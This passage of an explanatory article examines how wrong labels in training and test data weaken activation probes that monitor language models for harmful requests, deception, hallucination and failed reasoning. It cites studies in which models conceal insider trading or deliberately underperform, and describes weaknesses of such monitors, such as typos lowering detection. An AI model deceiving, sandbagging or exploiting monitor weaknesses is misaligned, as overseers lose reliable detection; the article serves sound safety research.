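# How Label Errors Degrade Probes and Other Monitors of a Model's Internal Representations

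## What does a probe learn from, and where can its labels be wrong?

A probe is a small classifier whose input is a neural network's activations, the lists of numbers that the network computes internally while it processes text. Safety teams train probes on language models to detect harmful requests, deception and other properties while the model is running. Training requires labelled examples, such as requests marked as attacks or harmless, and answers marked as deceptive or honest. The labels come from people, fixed rules or other language models, and some are wrong.

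Probes of this kind already run in commercial products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and reports that Google DeepMind has deployed such probes in the versions of Gemini that the public uses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a filter built at Anthropic to stop requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe on Claude's activations scores every exchange, and the system sends suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In a month-long trial on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

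Probes are attractive because they read activations the model computes anyway, adding almost no computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computation for the complete system at roughly 1%. By October 2026, *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) was calling probes a standard tool for real-time monitoring. It also points out that every new model needs a new probe, which means new labels.

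### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has its own activation vector. In Qwen2.5-7B, a mid-sized open model, that vector holds 3,584 numbers. A linear probe has one weight for each number, and its score is the weighted sum plus a constant:

s = w · x + b

Here x is the activation vector, w is the list of weights, and b is the constant. The two common ways of fitting a probe differ in how they compute w.

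Logistic regression converts the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and assigns each training example a loss of −log p if its label is positive or −log(1 − p) if it is negative. An optimiser adjusts w and b to minimise the total loss, usually with an added penalty on large weights. If the probe currently gives an example p = 0.99, the loss is 0.01 with a positive label and 4.6 with a negative one. A wrong label on a clear case therefore affects the weights far more than a correct one.

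The difference-in-means probe, also called a mass-mean probe, needs no optimiser. It takes the average activation of the positive examples, subtracts the average of the negative ones, and uses the result as the weights:

w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

When a probe's direction is the difference between the class averages, one wrong label among a thousand shifts those averages by about a thousandth of that example's distance from them, however clear-cut the example is. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, recommend this probe for a different reason. If a model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another, and the two directions are not at right angles, logistic regression tilts its weights away from the truth direction to cancel the interference, while the difference between the averages still points along it. The tilt is useful on test data of the same kind as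 the training data, and for such data Marks and Tegmark restore it by multiplying the difference by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix. They found the two methods about equally accurate. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found logistic regression better at detecting deception and high-stakes situations, but not sycophancy (agreeing with a user against the truth).

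A text has many tokens, so the team must also choose which tokens' activations to use. Some probes use only the last token's. Others score every token, then average the scores or take the highest.

### From a score to an alarm

A probe used with a threshold is a monitor, which flags any answer that scores above the threshold. Suppose a probe gives three deceptive answers the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three honest answers 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor flags two of the three deceptive answers, a true positive rate of 67%, and one of the three honest ones, a false positive rate of 33%. Raising the threshold to 0.65 removes the false positive and still catches the same two deceptive answers, but raising it to 0.8 misses the one that scored 0.7.

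AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. It measures the ranking and does not depend on a threshold. In the example, eight of the nine such pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Bajwa and Poesio prefer AUROC to accuracy because the scores of their two kinds of probe are centred differently, so no single threshold suits both. Wu and Wei report 1 − AUROC and call it the probe error. However, a deployed monitor has only one threshold, and a good AUROC does not guarantee good performance at that threshold.

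### What a label records

Label noise is any disagreement between the recorded label and the target property (the property the monitor is meant to detect), so the same label can be right for one monitor and wrong for another. This happens easily with deception, because a label may record a fact about the world (the statement is false), what the model did or was told to do (it contradicted its instructions, or a prompt told it to lie), or the model's internal state (it represents the statement as false and aims to mislead).

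*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses an answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro that shows the difficulty. Gemini was instructed to play a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House, after an incident nobody else knows about. The President asks whether there has been a breach and whether the documents are safe. Gemini assures him that everything is secure.

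The assurance is false within the story, but the facility doesn't exist, so there is no real-world fact for a label to record. The scenario comes from the honesty benchmark MASK, which would label the answer dishonest because it contradicts a fact in the instructions. But Gemini also wrote that its posture was ramrod straight and that adrenaline was coursing through its veins, which reads like fiction. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model took the situation to be real. When they asked several Google models whether MASK prompts looked like ones from actual use, the larger and newer models mostly found them implausible. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the question itself may have raised the suspicion. If Gemini was writing a story, the label "dishonest" is right for a monitor meant to detect contradictions but wrong for one meant to detect deceptive intent.

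The words can also be true while the label is "deceptive". Bajwa and Poesio build their deception data from 306 true facts, following a design from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Each fact appears twice, once after a system prompt that describes the assistant as honest and once after one that describes it as deceptive. They cut the last five words, so that the answer reads "The planet Pluto was reclassified as" in both versions, and train the probe only on activations over the remaining words. A fact-checker would give both versions the same label, but the recorded labels differ because they record the instruction. The design assumes that the model intended to finish the sentence falsely when the prompt described it as deceptive.

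Other datasets use a fact about the world as a proxy for the model's state. In Wu and Wei's sycophancy data, a user makes a claim, the assistant agrees, and the label is positive if the claim is false. The claims come from a large database of facts about people, such as which branch of the armed forces someone served in. A small model may not know these facts, in which case it agrees out of ignorance rather than sycophancy. Marks and Tegmark reduce this risk by defining truth as factuality and using statements simple enough that the models very probably know whether they are true. A prompt may also change what a model represents as true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini stop claiming this. They conclude that Gemini's belief about its own identity had probably changed, in which case the label "lying" would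 be wrong.

Finally, a label that is right for a whole exchange may be wrong for most of its tokens. Cunningham and colleagues label whole exchanges, but their probe has to score every token while Claude is still writing. If a harmful exchange and a harmless one begin with the same harmless passage, ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of one half throughout that passage. Their loss instead gives most weight to the tokens to which the probe gives the highest probability of harm, so the harmless opening of a harmful exchange has little effect on training.

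### Three models of label noise

Once the target is fixed, two flip rates describe how often the labels are wrong. The rate α is the chance that a truly negative example is labeled positive, and β is the chance that a truly positive one is labeled negative. The standard models of label noise differ in what α and β may depend on.

Label noise is symmetric when every example is equally likely to have its label flipped. For example, if a reviewer of suspected jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) presses the wrong key one time in twenty regardless of the prompt, the noise is symmetric, with α = β = 0.05.

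Class-dependent noise allows α and β to differ but keeps each constant within its class. Suppose reviewers are told to write "deceptive" only when they are sure, and they label 1,000 deceptive and 1,000 honest answers with α = 0.1 and β = 0.3. They label 800 answers deceptive, of which 100 are actually honest, and 1,200 honest, of which 300 are actually deceptive. The contamination shares, or the fractions of wrong labels within each labelled group, are then a = 12.5% and b = 25%. They are easy to confuse with the flip rates α and β, which count the same errors as fractions of the true classes.

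Under input-dependent noise, the flip rate varies from example to example, so α and β become functions α(x) and β(x). The two simpler noise models are special cases of this one, as shown by the surveys in *Label Noise* (2024) and *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026). Islam and colleagues consider input-dependent noise the realistic model, since hard or ambiguous examples attract more errors than easy ones. In cybersecurity, for example, Kramár and colleagues note that malicious requests closely resemble the valuable questions of people who defend computer systems. An LLM judge, a language model that labels examples in place of a person, might mark a defender's question as an attack because it contains the word "exploit". Such an error is also systematic, meaning that it follows a pattern the probe can learn. If every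 attack in the training data contained the word and no harmless request did, we could not tell from the labels whether the probe had learned to detect attacks or just the word, a problem known as aliasing.

Theorists usually assume that a positive label is more likely on a true positive than on a true negative with the same features. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) requires this at every point, as α(x) + β(x) < 1. Where the sum exceeds 1, a positive label is more likely on the true negative. A judge who misreads nearly every request of one type can violate the condition for that type, even if the average error rate over the whole dataset is low.

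### Where labels enter

Labels are used at four points in building a monitor, and the Gemini probes illustrate all of them. Kramár and colleagues fitted each probe to 3,175 training examples. A wrong training label shifts the probe's weights towards the labeller's mistake. The labeller may itself be a classifier. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on graded labels from a fine-tuned version of Claude Sonnet 4, so that model's mistakes entered the probe's training data.

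The next step is choosing settings. The Google DeepMind team trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest error on a separate validation set. Wrong labels in that set can lead a team to keep a worse probe.

The validation set also determined the threshold, the score at which the probe raises an alarm. A label error in this set moves the threshold even if the probe ranks every example perfectly. How far it moves depends on the weight given to each kind of mistake. The team weighted the false positive rate on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks, because a monitor that often stops harmless users is of little use. Its validation set held 8,283 ordinary prompts, some of them random samples of user traffic, and 483 attacks. Suppose that eight of the prompts labeled ordinary were actually attacks. Catching those eight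 would add as much to the penalty as missing about five of the 483.

In its tests, Anthropic's team set the threshold so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. This rule requires no labels on individual conversations, but treating 0.1% as the false positive rate assumes that practically everything in WildChat is harmless. Cunningham and colleagues report that the finished system flagged 0.05% of all queries. Anthropic's own summary calls this figure the refusal rate on harmless queries, which relies on the same assumption. If some of the flagged exchanges were real attacks, the true false positive rate was lower.

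Finally, labels can be wrong in the test set, which doesn't change the monitor but distorts its reported score. On a test set of known jailbreaks, all but one of Kramár and colleagues' classifiers missed more than 1% of the attacks. They suspect that labelling errors explain part of this poor performance, though they still consider every classifier far from perfect. Wu and Wei have a similar suspicion about their policy-violation data, which mix human votes, listed categories and the verdicts of LLM judges. Neither team measured how often its labels were wrong, but other researchers have done so for several safety datasets.

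### Noise outside the labels

A monitor can also fail on noisy input even when every label is correct. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) trained a probe to detect malicious prompts from the activations at the end of the user's message, then added about three typing errors to each test message. At a false positive rate of 1%, the true positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, so a threshold-free measure can miss a large drop in detection at a low false positive rate. Relabelling would not help here. The disturbance fades within about ten tokens of the typo, and appending a short fixed text to the message and taking the activations from there recovered 95% of the loss.

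Activations vary even when the text does not, because computers round numbers differently depending on the number format and on how many requests they process together. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) trained 768 probes and compared their classifications across these settings. On activations from the prompt, 0.076% of classifications changed. The rate rose to 12.9% where rounding had led the model to generate different words, because the probes were then classifying different text.

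Noisy input causes label noise when it also misleads the labeller. Islam and colleagues produce label noise this way by degrading images and having a pool of classifiers label them. If specks close the open top of a handwritten 4, for example, it looks like a 9 and may be labelled as one. A garbled or truncated transcript could mislead an LLM judge in the same way.

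## Which label errors occur in safety data?

Few label errors in safety data are random, and their frequency depends mainly on where the labels come from. Audits from 2025 and 2026 found error rates from under 2%, for a bug in one labelling script, to over 80%, for labels that a team reused from a different task.

### Human annotators

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect high-stakes conversations, meaning ones that could have serious real-world consequences. To check their labels, team members rated 20 examples from each of six test datasets on a scale from 1 to 10, with two people rating each example. After the team converted the ratings to "high" or "low", the two raters agreed on 78% of the examples. If each rater erred independently at the same rate e, they would disagree whenever exactly one of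 them was wrong, so 2e(1 − e) = 0.22 and each would be wrong about 13% of the time.

Ambiguity seems to matter more than length. Agreement was lowest, at 58%, on Aya Redteaming, a collection of prompts written to provoke harmful answers. These prompts average only 23 tokens, but many depend on cultural background. For example, a request for a funny story about sati, the burning of widows, looks harmless to a rater who doesn't know the word. Agreement was 85% on medical reports averaging 785 tokens. These figures are rough because there were only about 20 examples per dataset.

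Audits of older public datasets find disputed labels at a similar rate. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes a system that checks content against written safety policies, and reports flip rates of 14.7% for BeaverTails and 14.4% for ToxicChat, two datasets of harmful chat content. The team flipped a label only if three human auditors all agreed with the system's reasoning. The audit concentrated on content that the system considered a violation despite its label, so these figures are not overall error rates and provide little evidence about harmless content labelled harmful. The auditors also applied the policies of OpenAI and MLCommons, an industry consortium, rather than the datasets' own rules, so some flips may reflect the new standard rather than mistakes by the original labellers.

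Human error is therefore input-dependent. Both α and β rise on ambiguous examples, and some of those examples have no right answer at all.

### LLM judges

GPT-4o labelled all of McKenzie and colleagues' training and test data. It rated each example's stakes from 1 to 10 and also rated its own confidence, and the team discarded examples with middling ratings or low confidence. The human raters agreed with GPT-4o on 87% of the examples, more often than they agreed with each other. If the errors were again independent, GPT-4o would be wrong less than 1% of the time. But the 87% has a margin of error of about nine points, and at the lower end, GPT-4o's error rate would be 12%. The raters also saw only examples that had passed the filter, while a deployed monitor has to score ambiguous ones too.

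Comparing GPT-4o's labels with people's can't reveal mistakes that both make. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may have learned GPT-4o's interpretation of "high-stakes". The probes' test scores would not show this, because GPT-4o also labelled the test data.

Judges make more mistakes on some kinds of content than on others. In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for hallucinations, here meaning claims that the source document doesn't support. It reads a model's attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones, instead of its activations. They used published labels for three of their six models. For the other three, the judge was Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, which marked the unsupported phrases. They then reviewed 90 of the judge's responses, containing 220 marked phrases.

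Most of the errors were false alarms, and most of those came from two tasks: answering questions from a passage, and describing a business from a database record. In one description of a restaurant, the judge marked "located in Santa Barbara, CA" as unsupported because the address field was empty, although the record listed Santa Barbara as the city. The judge did much better on news summaries, leaving 17 of 30 unmarked. Bar-Shalom and colleagues give no overall error rate and consider the labels good enough for training. But α is clearly higher for the two list-like tasks than for summaries, and a monitor trained on such labels could learn to flag lists of details.

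An overall error rate can hide errors that are concentrated in one type of prompt. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, a public dataset for training safety classifiers. They agreed with 72.5% of the original labels, changed 15.2% from safe to harmful, and changed 12.3% from harmful to safe. Safe-to-harmful changes were much more common among adversarial prompts, which disguise a harmful request, than among other prompts (18.7% against 7.0%). The study suggests that automated labellers miss disguised harmful requests more often than people do. If so, the harmful prompts mislabelled as safe are concentrated among the attacks that are most important for a monitor to catch.

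Automated labels can also be quite accurate. *ATBench* (2026) is a benchmark of synthetic records of AI agents using tools. Five reviewers checked the whole dataset after automatic filtering and changed only a few of the safe/unsafe labels. They corrected more of the finer labels, such as the type of risk. All five reviewers belonged to the team that built the benchmark, and synthetic scenarios may be more clear-cut than real ones.

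### Labels taken from the instruction

Some deception datasets have no annotator, and the label records only whether the system prompt called for honesty or deception. Bajwa and Poesio's paired facts are an example, and follow the design of *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025). In this design, the researchers insert a true statement as if the model had written it, so the model doesn't choose its answer.

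When all the positive examples in a dataset are true statements, every positive label is wrong if the target property is saying something false. If the target is an intention to deceive, nobody knows the error rate, because there is no independent record of what the model intended.

Results with these probes are mixed. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original probe reached an AUROC above 0.96 on tests where a model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed. It also flagged some completely honest answers, and later work found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play. When Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe with the same prompts on Gemma 2 9B, it scored 0.374 on one part of the honesty benchmark MASK, worse than guessing.

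The activations probably contained the information the probes needed. Probes trained on part of each test dataset, using that dataset's own labels, scored at least 0.993 on the rest for nine out of ten datasets, though these probes may have relied on quirks of each dataset. Performance depended mainly on the instruction. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different pairs of prompts, sets of facts, layers and choices of tokens. The pair of prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the set of facts only 2.5%. On Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model, the prompts explained 71.0%.

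The prompts define the label, so changing them changes the property the probe learns. Prompts about lying under pressure raised the score on the same part of MASK from 0.374 to 0.697. However, the team picked the best prompts for each dataset after seeing the test results, so the higher score is an upper limit on what choosing a prompt could achieve.

Labels based on the model's own answers can also be wrong. Smith and colleagues describe a test in which a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that a correct answer will help to build a bioweapon, and demands a single letter in reply. The dataset labels a wrong answer as deceptive if the model answers correctly without the bioweapon claim. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained in the same reply that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model that wanted to deceive the user would be unlikely to reveal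 this. Smith and colleagues interpret the reply as a compromise between refusing and obeying the demand for one letter, although they allow that Gemma may have wanted to deceive the user and failed to suppress the explanation. The example comes from an early version of the dataset, which its makers have since revised.

A false answer may also be a reflex rather than a strategy. If developers train a model to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice, it will mislead Alice without necessarily trying to make her believe anything. Smith and colleagues recommend telling the two apart by changing the situation and checking whether the behaviour depends on what the listener believes, but few datasets include such checks.

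A team could instead label an answer deceptive only when the model's written reasoning states an intention to deceive. Such positives are usually clear. But this rule would label any deception that the model doesn't write out as honest, so the errors would be false negatives. A probe that detected only talk about deception would score perfectly on these labels. Smith and colleagues conclude that researchers don't yet have the confidently labelled examples of strategic deception needed to evaluate a detector.

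### Labels borrowed from another task

Teams sometimes reuse labels that were correct for a different question. A common case is labeling a response harmful because its prompt was. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) examines 41,944 responses by seven models to 6,000 prompts. Although 53% of the prompts were labeled malicious, only 1,535 responses (3.7%) were harmful. If every response were given its prompt's label, at least 93% of the "harmful" labels would be wrong.

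The error rate also depends on the model. Only 18 of the 6,000 prompts drew a harmful response from all seven models. Bar-Shalom and colleagues found a similar spread when they appended the same attack text to 3,000 harmful requests and sent them to six models. The attack succeeded on 7.8% of requests to Llama-2-13B and 51.6% to Mistral-Nemo-12B. Response labels collected on one model may therefore be wrong for another, even for identical prompts.

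Preference data causes a similar problem. In these datasets, annotators compare two responses and mark the better or safer one as "chosen", which doesn't mean that it is safe. For *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), researchers used GPT-4o-mini to check two such datasets. If we read "chosen" as safe and "rejected" as harmful, the contamination shares are:

| Dataset | Pairs | "Rejected" responses that are safe (a) | "Chosen" responses that are unsafe (b) |
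|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 43,452 | 2.1% | 82.2% |
| HH-RLHF | 49,388 | 87.2% | 6.6% |

The same labelling rule therefore fails in opposite ways, because both responses in a pair are usually unsafe in PKU-SafeRLHF and usually safe in HH-RLHF. The researchers kept only pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one, which left 11.8% of the data. GPT-4o-mini also makes mistakes, but they are unlikely to explain differences this large.

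### One label for every token

Developers usually train a monitor that scores every token or step by copying the whole response's label to each one. If an answer contains one hallucinated phrase, this marks all the accurate tokens around it as hallucinated too. These errors are all false positives, and when the phrase is short, most of the positive token labels are wrong.

Reasoning models allow a rough measurement. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) studied attempts at hard mathematics problems by two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They labeled every step of an attempt by whether its final answer was correct, and trained a probe on these labels. Separately, they had the model continue several times from various steps of each failed attempt. They called a step unrecoverable if at most 10% of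 the continuations reached the right answer, both from that step and from each later step they tested.

Of the smaller model's 22,877 failed attempts used for training, 55% were unrecoverable from the start, 39% became unrecoverable partway through, and 5% never did. Those 39% typically became unrecoverable about 70% of the way through (the median). So the model could still have succeeded from roughly a third of the steps labelled as failures, assuming that the three kinds of attempt are equally long and that the median equals the mean.

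Whether these labels are wrong depends on what the monitor is for. Subhnil and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and the log loss of logistic regression, a flexible enough probe trained on copied labels learns the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the activations so far. Copying is therefore harmless in principle when the monitor is meant to predict the outcome, but the early labels are errors when it is meant to show where the attempt went wrong.

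The probe predicted the outcome fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.81, but at a cut-off of 0.5 it missed 81% of the larger model's attempts that became unrecoverable partway. In ten training runs on the smaller model, no probe trained directly on the decisive step located it better than a simple rule that guesses the step from the length of the attempt.

Subhnil and colleagues suspect that the step labels were too noisy, since each was based on only 4 to 16 continuations. They had labelled some attempts twice, in separate collections with different numbers of continuations. Of 815 attempts classed as failing partway in one collection, 84 (10%) were classed differently in the other.

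### Ordinary traffic as negatives

Random conversations are a convenient source of negatives because nearly all of them are harmless. The only label errors are harmful conversations labelled harmless, so α is zero but β is not. Kramár and colleagues used random user traffic this way but did not measure how many attacks it contained.

This would be class-dependent noise if the hidden attacks resembled the known ones. But known attacks often come from benchmarks and hired testers, and real attackers may write differently. If one type of attack appears only in the traffic, every example of it is labelled harmless. For that type β(x) = 1, which violates the condition α(x) + β(x) < 1.

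### Faults in the pipeline

Software that produces or processes labels can also introduce errors. The answer checker in Subhnil and colleagues' study marked some correct answers wrong because of their format. For example, it counted "true" as a failure when the reference answer was "yes". It also counted failures for some true-or-false questions whose reference answer was stored as a letter, and for answers it could not parse.

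In one experiment that used a single failed attempt per problem, 13.6% of the smaller model's supposed failures and 20.3% of the larger model's were not verified failures. For the larger model, problems labelled as beyond its ability made up 43% of the dataset but 65% of the problems with suspect labels. This is expected, because a checker that rejects the right answer makes a problem look impossible however often the model solves it.

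The effect of label errors varied by experiment. Correcting the known format errors changed the main probe's AUROC by at most 0.004. Removing the suspect problems from the single-attempt experiment had a larger effect, increasing the AUROC lead of a classifier based on the model's internal features over the best classifier without them from 0.055 to 0.083. The experiment can't distinguish between two explanations for this increase. The wording of a question may indicate whether the checker will mishandle it, so that a classifier that reads only text can predict some of the wrong labels. Or the removed problems may have been easier to recognise from their text for other reasons.

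Bar-Shalom and colleagues found a smaller labeling error. Their judge sometimes listed a phrase as hallucinated and then retracted this in its explanation, but the script read only the list. This affected about 1.7% of marked phrases (49 of 2,967).

Benchmarks contain many errors of this mechanical kind. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched for them in 20,986 questions, using the answers of 114 models. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, models the chance that a model with ability θ gives the answer marked as correct:

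P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

Here σ is the logistic function, b is the question's difficulty, and a controls how sharply the chance of giving the marked answer changes with ability. That chance runs from c for the weakest models to d for the strongest. (These a and b are not the contamination shares.) Land and Bikel fitted each question twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. If d = 0 fits better, stronger models are less likely to give the marked answer, which suggests that the marked answer is wrong.

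The method flagged 874 questions, about 5% of those it could fit. The judge, GPT-5.4, considered 81% of these mislabelled or debatable, compared with 3% of the others. These figures imply that about 6.6% of the fitted questions have a wrong or debatable label. GPT-5.4 may make some of the same mistakes as the strong models whose disagreement triggers a flag, so Land and Bikel treat a flag as a reason to review a question, not to relabel it.

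Of the safety questions, 4–7% were flagged, after many that every model answered identically had been removed. The highest rate, 32%, was in a set from RM-Bench, a benchmark for models that score responses. It pairs a terse response, marked as better, with a detailed one containing planted errors. The terseness was often a worse flaw than the planted error.

Rules like this one, which reward a response for fitting the benchmark's design rather than for being better, were the most common cause of the errors that Land and Bikel found by hand. Other errors were already in older datasets, such as the school math problems in GSM8K, and were copied into newer benchmarks. The remaining cases had no single best answer. In one, both responses correctly gave an angle as 37° and differed only in layout.

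### Which errors are close to random?

The table compares the sources. "Positive" means harmful, deceptive, hallucinated or failed, depending on the dataset.

| Source of labels | Noise model | Main direction of error | Typical rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | Input-dependent, worse on ambiguous cases | Both | About 13% per rater, if errors are independent |
| LLM judges | Input-dependent, clustered by type of content | Varies: false positives in question answering, missed positives in disguised attacks | 13% disagreement with people on filtered data; 27.5% on WildGuardMix |
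| Instruction given to the model | Systematic | False positives | All positives, if the target is a false statement; unknown for intent |
| Prompt label applied to the response | Systematic, varies by model | False positives | At least 93% of positives in one corpus |
| Preference label read as a safety label | Systematic, varies by dataset | Either | 82–87% of one labelled group |
| Response label copied to every step | Systematic, depends on position | False positives early in the response | About a third of steps in failed reasoning attempts |
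| Ordinary traffic used as negatives | Class-dependent at best | Missed positives | Not measured |
| Faulty checkers and parsers | Systematic, depends on format | False positives | 1.7% of marked phrases; 14–20% of supposed failures |
| Mechanical benchmark rules | Systematic, depends on the rule | Either | About 5% flagged, up to 32% in one set |

None of these sources is purely random. The closest are slips by careful annotators on clear cases, and the sampling error in Subhnil and colleagues' step labels. If the true chance of success from a step is 10%, the measured rate over eight continuations has a standard deviation of about ten percentage points, so it often falls above or below the cut-off by chance. This noise is still input-dependent, because it flips far more labels near the cut-off than elsewhere. But the luck of each draw is unrelated to a problem's topic or wording, so a probe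 cannot learn to predict it.

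## How much do random label errors harm a probe?

Random label errors mostly increase the number of labels needed to train a probe. If 20% of the labels flip at random, the dataset trains a probe about as well as a clean one 36% of its size, but with enough data the probe usually reaches the same solution as it would with clean labels. Few of the errors in safety data are this random, so these results describe a mild case. Even in this case, the errors harm some ways of fitting a probe much more than others.

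### What flips do to the labels

Let η be the true chance that an example with given activations is positive. A positive label can arise in two ways. The example may be a true positive whose label survives, which has probability (1 − β)η, or a true negative whose label flips, which has probability α(1 − η). Adding the two gives the chance of a positive label:

η̃ = α + (1 − α − β)η

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* proves this formula even for flip rates that vary from example to example, but here α and β are constants. If both equal r, the formula becomes

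η̃ − ½ = (1 − 2r)(η − ½)

As long as r is below one half, η̃ is on the same side of ½ as η, so a classifier that picks the more likely label makes the same decision at every point with or without the noise. The factor 1 − 2r, the relative signal strength, measures how strongly the noisy labels favour the correct class compared with clean ones. At r = 0.2 it is 0.6, so a class with a 0.9 chance under clean labels has a 0.74 chance under noisy ones.

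With a flip rate of r, a threshold of t on the true probability becomes t + r(1 − 2t) on the noisy one, so only a threshold of ½ stays the same. A monitor meant to raise an alarm at a probability of 0.9 should do so at 0.74 if it was trained on labels with 20% flipped. If the team left the threshold at 0.9, an ideal probe would never raise an alarm, because its probabilities couldn't exceed 0.8.

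Unequal flip rates move even the ½ boundary. If reviewers never mark an honest answer as deceptive but overlook 30% of the deceptive ones, then α = 0, β = 0.3 and η̃ = 0.7η, so a noisy label is more likely than not to be "deceptive" only where η exceeds 0.71. Suppose the two classes are equally common and their activations form round Gaussian clouds with centres three standard deviations apart. The ideal classifier for the true labels catches 93% of deceptive answers at a false positive rate of 6.7%. The ideal classifier for the noisy labels catches 88% at a false positive rate of 3.6%.

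The label errors here make the threshold wrong but don't change the ranking. Whenever α + β is below 1, η̃ rises with η, so a probe that learned η̃ exactly would rank examples in the same order as one that learned η, and would have the same AUROC on correctly labelled test data. A team that knew β could fix the monitor by lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.35. It could also ignore the probabilities and choose the threshold that gives an acceptable false positive rate on trusted negatives.

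All of this assumes a probe flexible enough to learn η̃ and unlimited data to learn it from. A real linear probe has neither.

### How many more labels a noisy dataset needs

The difference-in-means probe shows how noise interacts with limited data. A share a of the labelled positives are really negative, so their average activation is (1 − a)μ⁺ + aμ⁻. For the labelled negatives, the average is (1 − b)μ⁻ + bμ⁺. The probe's weights are the difference between the two:

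w̃ = (1 − a − b)(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

The wrong labels shorten the weight vector without changing its direction, and only the direction affects the ranking. This holds even if the classes aren't Gaussian, but the mislabelled examples must be typical of their true class. Otherwise, their average would not be μ⁺ or μ⁻.

A shorter vector is easier to lose among sampling errors. Suppose that each activation has d numbers, that each number varies independently within a class with standard deviation σ, and that the n labels are split evenly. Each coordinate of the difference then has a sampling error with variance 4σ²/n. Together these errors have a length of about 2σ√(d/n), and nearly all of it is at right angles to the true direction. Random flips leave this length unchanged. With balanced classes and equal flip rates, a = b = r, so the ratio of error to signal is

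2σ√(d/n) / ((1 − 2r)‖μ⁺ − μ⁻‖)

To bring this ratio back to its value for clean labels, the team must multiply n by 1/(1 − 2r)².

| Flip rate r | Relative signal strength | Labels needed, compared with clean data | Clean labels that 10,000 noisy ones are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 times | 6,400 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.8 times | 3,600 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 6.3 times | 1,600 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 25 times | 400 |

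At the 13% error rate estimated earlier for human raters of high-stakes conversations, the multiplier would be about 1.8 if the errors were random. Class-dependent noise increases the number of labels needed about as much as symmetric noise with the same average error rate. For example, the reviewers in the first section, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.3, produced contamination shares of 12.5% and 25%. This contamination shrinks the difference in means to 62.5% of its length. After allowing for the unequal sizes of the two labelled groups, the team needs about 2.7 times as many labels.

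The same multiplier appears without any assumption about the shape of the classes. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) proves this for a loss that the difference-in-means probe minimises. Under that loss, a classifier's excess loss on clean data (how far its loss is above the lowest achievable) is 1/(1 − 2r) times its excess loss on noisy data. Excess loss from sampling typically shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so offsetting the multiplier again takes 1/(1 − 2r)² times as many labels.

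How much harm a team notices depends on how many labels it starts with. The next table applies the formula to the two Gaussian classes above, in 3,584 dimensions, the size of an activation in Qwen2.5-7B. The AUROC is Φ(3 cos θ/√2), where θ is the angle between the learned direction and the true one, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The best possible value is 0.983, at θ = 0.

| Labels | AUROC, no flips | AUROC, 20% flips | AUROC, 40% flips |
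|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| 100,000 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

Randomly flipping 20% of the labels makes almost no difference to a probe trained on 100,000 labels, but it doubles the error of a probe trained on 1,000. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so these figures show only the general pattern.

### Why the choice of probe matters

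Van Rooyen and colleagues study the unhinged loss. For a score s, it is 1 − s if the label is positive and 1 + s if the label is negative. It resembles the hinge loss of support vector machines, which is max(0, 1 − s) for a positive label, but it can fall below zero.

Whatever the score, the losses for the two possible labels add up to 2. If the loss with the correct label is ℓ, the loss with the wrong one is therefore 2 − ℓ, and the expected loss when labels flip with probability r is

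(1 − r)ℓ + r(2 − ℓ) = (1 − 2r)ℓ + 2r

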